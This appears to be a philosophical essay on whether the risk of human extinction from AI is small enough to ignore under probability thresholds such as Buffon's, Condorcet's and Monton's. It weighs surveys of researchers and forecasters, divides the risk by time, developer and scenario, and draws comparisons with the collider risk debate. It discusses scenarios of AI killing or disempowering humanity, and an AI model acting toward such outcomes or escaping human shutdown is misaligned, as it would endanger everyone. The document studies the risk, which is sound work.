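| Alex Turner | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Within ten years | One in three |

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, conducted in November, in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The result shows unease, but it measures opinions about policy rather than estimates of extinction risk. A researcher could want a slowdown because she thinks the chance of extinction is 30%, or 0.1%, or because she is worried about something else.

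Several of these questions cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Disempowered people would have lost control over their future, but they might live out their natural lives. One of the 59 leaders put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment had a significant chance. The leaders' median of 25% is therefore not an estimate of anyone's chance of being killed, and it includes wars and engineered diseases as well as AI. Even so, it would have to be reduced a great deal to come near a negligibility threshold. If AI killed everyone in only one in a hundred of the outcomes counted in the 25%, the chance would still be one in 400.

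The expert panel's definition of a catastrophe includes events that up to nine tenths of humanity would survive, so an average person's risk of death is at least a tenth of the panel's figure. With slow progress, that minimum is about one in 12,500 by 2030, which is slightly below Buffon's threshold and well above Condorcet's. With rapid progress, it is 1% by 2100. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also counts much milder outcomes as "catastrophic", so its figures should not be read as estimates of extinction risk. The 272 experts it surveyed judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years.

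### The lowest figures

People in the field call such an estimate *p(doom)*, though Scribner notes that "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%. At the other end, Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He offers no number and says that any guess is a wild one. If a nuclear holocaust had a 1% chance, doom would have to be more than 1,400 times less likely than that to fall below Condorcet's threshold.

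In the 2022 tournament, people who had practiced forecasting gave low estimates. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI this century as near 3%. According to Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, compared with 6% for the experts. Since AI is only one of those causes, the superforecasters' median for AI would be at most 1% if their forecasts were consistent. Seven participants answered exactly zero for AI, and among the remaining superforecasters and domain experts, one in twenty gave about one in a million or less.

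The people who gave low estimates may be right. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. This counts a little in favor of the low estimates, although predicting forecasts is a different skill from predicting extinction. There are also good reasons to expect an outcome less bad than extinction. Some of the 2026 panel thought that smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before AI could kill a tenth of the population, and killing everyone would take longer still.

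### The Low Risks Argument

Kosonen examines what she calls the Low Risks Argument for dismissing all existential risks, those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. According to this argument, the risks are so improbable that people should make decisions as though they were certain not to happen. If it worked, people who ignore small probabilities could easily answer those who give priority to the far future.

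Kosonen replies that the argument must specify a time period, since humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think even a very conservative estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction would be one in 1,000. Kosonen thinks nobody should ignore chances this large, and she would reject any way of describing the possibilities that implied that people should.

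The risk from asteroids is a better candidate for neglect than the risk from AI. Astronomers are confident that they have found every asteroid more than ten kilometers wide in at least 99% of the sky. Kosonen puts the chance that an undiscovered one will hit the Earth within a century at one in 150 million. If the impact had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction would be one in 15 billion. That is far below one in a million, and we can be somewhat confident of it because astronomers have looked for the asteroids, which nobody can do with AI systems that don't exist yet.

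Under tail discounting, even a tiny chance of extinction counts if better and worse futures are both probable enough. Kosonen thinks they are, because the future might contain so much human and animal suffering that extinction would have been better, and technology might instead make it far better than the present. Similarly, if a person ranks her possible futures by how long she lives, being killed by AI in ten years is not an extreme outcome, because she has a far from negligible chance of dying sooner of something else.

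But most people who want to ignore small risks don't have tail discounting in mind, and Kosonen's reply to them depends on how reliable the estimates are. Greaves and MacAskill started from an earlier survey of AI researchers, whose median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and lowered it to one in 1,000 to leave a wide margin for error. Someone who thinks such surveys are worthless has no reason to accept the lower figure either.

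### Who answers the surveys, and what they mean

The people who answer the surveys may not be typical. Mitchell, an AI researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, was invited to take the 2023 survey but didn't. She suspects that the people who do take part are more junior, or keener to have their voices heard.

Who chooses to answer can change the result. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, about three times the researchers' mean. The 59 leaders had mostly chosen to work on these dangers, and their lowest answer was 5%. In the 2022 tournament, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may also have been unusual.

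AI Impacts argues convincingly that the 5% median in its survey didn't come from worried researchers replying in greater numbers. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95% of those who began the survey reached the end, and people who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else. About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted never took the survey, but even if all of them would have answered zero, the mean would still be about 2.4%, or 240 times Buffon's threshold.

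The same reply strengthens another objection. Dietterich, also speaking to Scientific American, doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. People who can hardly remember thinking about the subject can't have done one. If they give the same answer as the specialists, both groups may have picked a number that sounds suitably small.

AI Impacts considers a version of this worry, that people who say 5% might really mean something like 0.01% or 0.000001%. This would matter for thresholds, because 0.01% is one in 10,000, exactly Buffon's cutoff, and 0.000001% is one in 100 million, below both his and Condorcet's. AI Impacts asked the question with four wordings and got medians of 5% or 10% each time. That doesn't settle the matter, because someone who uses 5% to mean "unlikely" may do so every time, and all four wordings covered other terrible outcomes along with extinction.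 The tournament is better evidence that people meant what they said. Its forecasters worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate, and the experts still gave medians of a few percent.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that did not ask for probabilities. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and the answers did not support the field's reputation for being fixated on existential threats. This is useful evidence about what researchers think is urgent, but a researcher who worries most about misinformation, which she can already see, may still think that extinction has a 5% chance. Whatever worries her most, she could ignore that chance only if it were below t.

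### Numbers with no data behind them

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects to high and low estimates alike, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". The odds of dying in a plane crash are calculated from a century of flights, but nobody has data from which to calculate the odds of extinction. Shendruk quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. She thinks combining the forecasts only turns many baseless numbers into one. Even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who puts the figure at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.

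In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) gives a philosophical reason to distrust such estimates. Some philosophers estimate the risk by imagining layers of protection, all of which must fail before AI can destroy humanity. Grossi argues that any estimate made this way is subject to uncertainty about which options people have and which states of the world are possible. But he thinks that someone with no evidence either way should assign doom a higher probability than might first seem right, because of how the layers are related. Relations between layers can change the result. Four independent layers that each have an even chance of failing will all fail one time in sixteen, but if a single flaw would defeat all four, they will all fail half the time.

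These critics give people good reason not to care whether a survey's estimate is 5% or 10%, but no reason to use zero. If there is no evidence for 5%, there is no evidence for one in a billion either, and anyone who ignores the risk as negligible is relying on a number about that small. As with the asteroid missile, treating an unknown chance as zero means choosing the most reassuring figure.

It is also hard to reach a very small probability by distrusting other people's large ones. Suppose a skeptic is 99% sure that the danger is zero and gives the researchers a 1% chance of being right that extinction has a 5% probability. Her own probability is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is five times Buffon's threshold. To get below one in a million, she would have to give the researchers less than a one in 50,000 chance of being right, and few people should be that confident about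 anything they have only read about.

This reasoning need not let anybody frighten us with an invented disaster, because we can have strong evidence against a story even without statistics. Kosonen retells Dylan Balfour's story in which a stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organization is about to release a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger says that the brewery that makes a certain ale is also developing vaccines, and that Pascal can keep it running by buying him a pint. No statistics exist on this brewery, but what people know about strangers who want a free drink is strong evidence against his claim.

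A skeptic about AI risk needs comparably strong evidence, but hers is weaker. Shendruk suspects that somebody benefits from the hype when insiders warn of extinction. That may be true of people who sell AI, but it explains less about Coxon and Turner, who had left their companies. Scribner cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which says today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. This is real evidence of safety for the present, but Hubinger agrees with it, and his estimate is about the next ten years.

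Shendruk also remarks that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. We should distrust people who announce that the world is about to end, but anyone who checks the record of such predictions will find only failures, because nobody would survive a correct one to record it.

Someone outside AI research can take the uncertainty seriously without estimating the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because he doesn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million expected lives. This calculation assumes that the probability is at least 0.1% to begin with. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could not accept that assumption,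 but could still agree with Gowers that the question deserves study.

### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The best case for a very low figure comes from thinking about how extinction would happen. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer 2025) describes a project at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has long studied nuclear war. Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe them out. They asked only whether an AI could succeed if it tried, not how likely it was to try.

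Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter. Disease is more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. But Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everybody, and that AI could help to spread it. Vermeer thinks it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction, but doesn't rule it out.

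This is a reason to lower the estimates, but "very hard" could mean a one in ten chance of success or one in a million. The chance of extinction through a deliberate attack is the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that it would succeed. If the chance of a serious attempt is 10%, its chance of success must be under one in 1,000 to bring the total below Buffon's threshold, and under one in 100,000 to bring it below one in a million. Vermeer doesn't offer figures like these, and he is skeptical of their value.

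His argument is also a much weaker reason to think that any one person will survive than to think that humanity will. If a pathogen killed 99.99% of people, the survivors might rebuild, which would matter enormously to anyone who cares mainly about the far future. But a person alive at the time would have a 99.99% chance of dying instead of a 100% chance. To show that individuals may ignore the danger, a skeptic would have to argue that AI is very unlikely to kill people on a vast scale, and Vermeer accepts that it might.

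### How low a skeptic's figure would have to be

The table compares each proposed threshold with the researchers' median and with Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figure. It applies every threshold to the whole period an estimate covers, although Buffon meant his for a single day. The last column gives the expected deaths, out of eight billion people, when the chance of extinction equals the threshold.

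| Threshold | How far below 5% | How far below 1 in 1,000 | Expected deaths at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 500 times | 10 times | 800,000 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | About 7,200 times | About 145 times | About 55,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50,000 times | 1,000 times | 8,000 |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 100 trillion times | 2 trillion times | 0.000004 |

A skeptic could reasonably put the risk below Buffon's threshold. She might think that one in 1,000 is still ten times too high, and the most optimistic forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave estimates a hundred times lower than that. If such low estimates are right, and people may ignore chances below one in 10,000, they may ignore the risk of extinction from AI.

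It is hard to believe that even optimists are entitled to ignore the risk. If the probability of extinction is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, and with each death valued at $6 million, removing the danger would be worth $48 billion. Someone who counts the risk in full can accept the optimists' probability, decide that most proposed precautions cost too much, and still want the cheap ones. If she applied Buffon's threshold instead, she would have to refuse even a precaution that cost a dollar. She could justify a free one only if she let small chances break ties.

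Monton's threshold doesn't have this drawback. Just below it, the danger to everyone now alive is valued at about $24, so ignoring it would do little harm. But the optimists' estimate of one in a million is about two billion times the threshold. Only the seven forecasters who answered zero are below it, and they don't need a threshold, because an estimate of zero leaves no risk to ignore.

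## Whether AI extinction risk could be divided or reduced below a threshold

Most published estimates of AI extinction risk are far above Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds over ten years or a century, but some fall below them when converted to a risk per day. A skeptic who can't show that the total risk is small might therefore divide it into parts and try to show that each part is small.

### Days, hours and microseconds

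Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, which is the bottom of Evan Hubinger's range, and that the danger is the same every day. If P is the chance of extinction over n days, the risk on each day is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Ten years have about 3,652 days, so the daily risk is about one in 35,000. That is below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 and above Condorcet's of one in 144,768. A 5% risk over a century comes to about one in 712,000 a day, which is below both thresholds. The table shows how short a period must be for its share of the risk to fall below each threshold.

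| Threshold | If the risk is 10% over ten years | If the risk is 5% over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 days | 71 days |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 5.7 hours | 4.9 days |
| 1 in a million | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| Monton, about 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1.5 microseconds | 31 microseconds |

The last row has no practical use, because nobody makes decisions that last 1.5 microseconds. But people do make decisions for a day at a time, and Buffon meant his threshold of one in 10,000 to apply to a single day. Someone who applied it literally could ignore a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Alex Turner's estimate of one in three over the same period would barely exceed the threshold, at about one in 9,000 a day. If the daily risk stayed just below one in 10,000, this person could ignore it every day, even though AI would have a 97% chance of killing everyone within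 a century.

A daily threshold therefore doesn't suit a danger that lasts longer than a day. Buffon's 56-year-old man doesn't worry about dying before tomorrow, but he may still make a will or insure his life, because those decisions concern the next thirty years. A developer that builds a powerful system likewise exposes people to danger for as long as the system exists, and it should consider the risk over that whole period. If people must evaluate relevantly similar choices together, as Nicholas Smith and Monton say, the developer can't avoid this by deciding each morning whether to keep the system running and counting only that day's risk. Those daily decisions are alike in every way that matters, so the developer has to add up their risks.

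The danger is also unlikely to be the same every day. Kosonen notes that there may be a few especially dangerous moments, such as the development of artificial general intelligence, and much less risk afterward. If the whole 10% risk fell within a single year, the risk on each day of that year would be about one in 3,500, which is too high for Buffon to ignore. So he would have to consider a sudden danger but ignore a gradual one that was equally likely to kill everyone.

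### Developers, releases and engineers

Dividing the danger among the people who create it seems less artificial, because each is responsible for only some of it. Suppose ten developers each release twenty models a year for ten years, and each employs 5,000 engineers who work on all its models. Suppose also that the 10% risk divides equally into independent parts. The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

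| Part of the danger | Number of parts | Risk from each | Thresholds it falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer's work over ten years | 10 | 1 in 95 | None |
| One model release | 2,000 | 1 in 19,000 | Buffon's |
| One engineer's work over ten years | 50,000 | 1 in 475,000 | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| One engineer's work on one release | 10 million | 1 in 95 million | Buffon's, Condorcet's and one in a million |

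Again, the danger cannot realistically be divided finely enough to fall below Monton's threshold. Every engineer would have to perform about 13 separate dangerous acts a second, day and night, for ten years.

The developer is the most natural unit of responsibility in the table because it chooses what to build, profits from it and can stop. Each release is also a real decision, since somebody has to approve it. But a developer that approves twenty releases a year makes the same kind of choice each time, with similar methods and for similar reasons. If any choices are similar enough to evaluate together, these are, and the developer's 200 releases add up to the one in 95 chance in the first row.

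In response to the case of the two skiers, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggested adding up only the risks that fall on the same person. AI releases all endanger the same 8.3 billion people, so their risks add up even under this narrow rule. The ten developers' risks also add up from any one person's point of view, because she can die only once and it hardly matters to her which developer kills her.

The individual engineer is a harder case. She makes her own choices, but she controls little of what her employer does, and somebody would probably replace her if she resigned. Evaluating all her work together raises her share of the risk to only one in 475,000. Kosonen quotes Parfit's view that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm, even if it hurts nobody by itself. If Parfit is right, a small share doesn't excuse the engineer, though she may be less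 to blame than the executive who approves the release.

People in aviation already take small shares of a risk seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 flight hours and that skipping one preflight briefing would hardly ever cause a crash. Most people still admire a pilot who trains for emergencies she will probably never face. The essay suggests taking a risk seriously if its probability is at least one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. The AI risk easily passes this test, since it is reasonable to consider the whole 10%. But the risk of driving to the library also passes if it is reasonable to consider a lifetime of short trips. A defender of thresholds may therefore find that the test allows us to ignore very few risks.

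### Dismissing scenarios one at a time

Skeptics can also divide the danger by the way it might happen. Lundgren describes such a dispute in *AI Risks and Do We Have to Care About the Implausible?* Some proponents of AI safety, such as Nick Bostrom, have proposed elaborate scenarios, and critics such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi think people should ignore these scenarios because they are implausible. Lundgren thinks his and Stefánsson's case against the de minimis principle bears on this indirectly. If people shouldn't use the principle, they can't dismiss a scenario just because it is implausible, but they aren't committed to acting on it either. After evaluating the risk, they may decide that it warrants serious action, that it doesn't, or that the scenario was never as implausible as the critics said.

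An elaborate scenario is nearly always improbable, because any of its details could turn out wrong. If a million stories about how AI kills everyone shared a 10% chance of extinction equally, each would have a one in ten million chance of coming true. A critic could correctly call every story far-fetched and still be wrong to conclude that extinction is far-fetched. She needs a reason for doubt that applies to all the stories, such as evidence that people will always be able to shut AI systems down.

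Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains that when other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. Chappell finds both positions unreasonable. He thinks there is a credible near-term risk if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive. The chance of extinction would be lower than 1%, because humanity might well survive. But if such technology had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the risk would be one in 1,000, still ten times Buffon's threshold.

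None of these divisions affects tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and removes a total probability of t from each end. Splitting extinction into hours, developers or stories doesn't change its place in the ranking.

Kosonen's argument that tail discounting counts even a tiny chance of extinction depends on what the ranking covers. She has in mind the far future, which might contain enough suffering to be worse than extinction. If we count only people now alive and rank outcomes by how many of them AI kills, extinction ranks last. If t is one in 10,000, a 10% risk of extinction then keeps nearly all its weight, but a one in 20,000 risk gets none.

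Kosonen considers the objection that tail discounting defeats the purpose of ignoring small probabilities if it still counts an outcome as unlikely as extinction might be. Someone who agrees could instead compare each option with doing nothing in each possible state of the world, and ignore the most extreme differences. At a threshold of one in a million, a precaution with a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction would then count for nothing, because the enormous difference it might make is too improbable. Kosonen replies that this version leads to the same problem as in the asteroid case, where every operator does nothing and everybody dies.

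### Using a threshold to excuse doing nothing

In the asteroid case, a threshold excuses people who fail to prevent a disaster, not people who might cause one. Similarly, someone can think AI is quite likely to kill everyone and still say she needn't do anything about it, because the chance that her own action would prevent this is negligible.

Even if AI is likely to cause extinction, any one person's chance of preventing it could be tiny. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people who work in AI safety put the chance of extinction within a decade at figures like 10% or 50%, never at one in a sextillion. Thornley (2026) replies in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that what matters is the chance that a particular action averts the disaster. Thornley imagines that everyone has a 50% chance of going to hell, and that a stranger promises to save them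 all in exchange for your wallet. Hell is likely, but handing over your wallet is extremely unlikely to prevent it. Thornley nevertheless thinks one person's chance of averting an AI disaster is high enough to matter, partly because the outcome is still so unsettled.

Such chances vary enormously in size. At one extreme, in Balfour's (2020) *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger tells Pascal that humanity will die out unless Pascal buys him a pint. Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that a secret organization is preparing the disease that would cause this and, if it is, a one in a million chance that his £2 will save the vaccine. Together, these give a one in a quadrillion chance that buying the pint prevents extinction. The mugger says that ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so the pint saves ten expected lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance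 of going extinct later anyway. The mugger accepts this, which reduces the figure to 0.1 expected lives, and Pascal buys the pint.

At the other extreme, Gowers values a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk at more than eight million expected lives. He was discussing the work of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who announced that he was turning to AI safety right after receiving a Fields Medal. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematicians can, but he thinks the problem needs everyone's help.

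The table counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive. Its middle rows use Kosonen's deliberately cautious figures: AI has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century, and $1 billion of safety work would remove a hundredth of that chance.

| What somebody does | Chance that it prevents extinction | Expected lives saved | Thresholds it falls below |
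|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal buys the pint | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| A donor gives $10,000 to AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 0.83 | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| Many donors give $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 | Buffon's |
| Mathematicians cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million | None |

Nobody here is excused under Monton's threshold, not even Pascal. Under Buffon's, Pascal is excused, but so are the donors, who could together save 83,000 expected lives at about $12,000 each. A threshold of one in a trillion would put the pint and the donation on opposite sides, but the only reason to choose it would be that it gives the answers we already wanted.

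If Pascal cares only about people now alive, he can refuse the mugger without a threshold. Kosonen cites an estimate that anti-malaria bed nets save a life for a little over $4,000. At that price, three cents' worth of nets would save as many expected lives as the pint, so even without discounting the mugger's story, Pascal would do much more good by spending the £2 on nets.

The same comparison could lead the donor to give her money to something other than AI safety. Her $10,000 would save about 2.5 lives if spent on bed nets, three times the 0.83 in the table. But if the chance of a catastrophe is 5% instead of one in 1,000, her donation to AI safety would save about 42 expected lives. Her best choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how far money can reduce that likelihood, and she has no reason to estimate either if she rounds her chance of making a difference down to zero.

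Evaluating all her own donations together still leaves her chance of preventing extinction far below one in a million. If she gives $10,000 every year for forty years, her total chance is about one in 250 million, although that is worth 33 expected lives. Counting everyone's donations together, as the collective test requires, raises the chance to one in 100,000 on the figures above, which is still below Buffon's threshold.

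A reader's comment on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggests that a mugging is suspicious because the number lacks evidence, not because of its size. If good astronomical models gave an asteroid-tracking program a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, people should take that chance at face value. This explains why Pascal's numbers, which he made up at the bar, are so unconvincing. It also counts somewhat against the donor, whose estimate of one in 10 billion is the product of several guesses.

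### How low the risk would have to be when everyone is exposed

Better safeguards or slower development might make people safer, but dividing the risk does not. A 10% risk would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 to reach Buffon's threshold and by about 14,500 to reach Condorcet's. With 8.3 billion people exposed, expected deaths would still be about 830,000 at Buffon's threshold and 57,000 at Condorcet's, compared with 0.000004 at Monton's.

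Many people would accept a fairly high threshold for a risk to one person. If a single patient has a one in 10,000 chance of dying in an operation, the expected number of deaths is only 0.0001. A defender of Buffon's threshold might say that it still applies when everybody faces the same risk at once, because each person's chance of dying is still one in 10,000 and nobody has a stronger complaint just because others are in danger too.

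But suppose a developer has to choose between two systems. The first has a one in 11,000 chance of killing everyone. The second is certain to kill exactly 100 people, and everyone on Earth is equally likely to be among them. If the developer applies Buffon's threshold, it ignores the danger from the first system but counts the 100 deaths from the second, so it chooses the first, with about 755,000 expected deaths. This choice is also worse for every person on Earth, because each has a one in 11,000 chance of being killed by the first system and a one in 83 million chance with the second. The developer therefore can't justify it by saying that only individuals' complaints matter.

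Physicists have had a similar argument about a particle collider. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses the fear that experiments at the RHIC collider would produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would start a reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists argued from astronomical evidence that the chance was below one in 50 million, and called this a safe bound. That is roughly an American's annual chance of dying in a shark attack, which hardly anyone worries about. But multiplying the bound by the six billion people then alive gives up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks the government would never have authorized an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the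 multiplication absurd.

Kent is right to multiply the probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. The shark comparison shows only that one person can reasonably accept a risk of that size to herself, but the collider's operators were deciding for everyone. By Kent's standard, a risk of extinction is negligible only if expected deaths are well below one. For today's population, that means a probability well below one in 8.3 billion, and Buffon's threshold is 830,000 times that figure.

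Kent also compares the collider with British rules for radioactive waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone gives a limit of about one in a quadrillion a year. That is only twice Monton's threshold, although Monton based his on what he would pay to play a coin game.

A developer could object that these limits ignore the benefits of AI. Kent accepts that benefits can justify taking a risk, but points out that they can't make it negligible. Arthur Compton, a leading physicist in the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million. A risk that size of killing everyone alive today would mean about 25,000 expected deaths. Kent found no calculation that could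 have produced the three-in-a-million figure. Even if the figure was sound, Compton was accepting the risk for the sake of the war effort, not treating it as zero.

A defender of thresholds could divide t by the number of people exposed. Buffon's one in 10,000 for a single person would become about one in 83 trillion for everyone, which keeps expected deaths at 0.0001. This limit is sensible, but like Fiksel's, it is no longer based on probability alone. Monton's threshold is already 24 times lower than this, so it would not need to be lowered.

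It is hard to see how a developer could show that the risk from AI was this low. Another paper on the collider, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, says that when scientists try to exclude a global catastrophe, even a one in a million chance of error is far from negligible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a developer's argument for the safety of its system contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the system has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The risk is then at least one in 10,000, however small a figure the argument gives. To bring this part of the risk down to one in a million, the developer would need an argument with no more than a one in 10,000 chance of containing such a mistake. The physicists could at least point to the Moon, which has survived 4.5 billion years of natural collisions similar to those in the collider, but AI developers have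 no comparable record.
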